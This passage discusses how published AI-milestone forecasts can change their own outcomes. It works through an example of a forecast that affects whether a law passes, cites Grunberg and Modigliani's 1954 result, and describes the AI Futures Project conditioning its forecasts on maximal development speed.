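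A forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for it. Suppose that the chance of a milestone is 45% without a law and 30% with one, and that the law has the same effect in every world. Suppose too that the chance of the law passing is 0.8 times the published forecast *p*. An accurate forecast then has to satisfy

p = 0.45 − 0.15 × 0.8p,

which gives *p* ≈ 40%. If the forecaster published 45% instead, the law would have a 36% chance of passing and the true chance of the milestone would be just under 40%. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast can exist under fairly general conditions, provided that people's reactions don't jump suddenly. In practice nobody knows the 0.8.

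A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Investors who believe a valuable milestone is close may pay for the data centres needed to reach it, and companies that expect rivals to race may speed up first. The same publication can make its forecast less likely to come true by alarming legislators and more likely by encouraging investors.

The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so it does not have to predict the reaction. If a law or a long pause slowed development below that pace, the project's dates would be untestable. Researchers could still score short-term forecasts of inputs, such as compute growth under existing contracts or AI's measured uplift.
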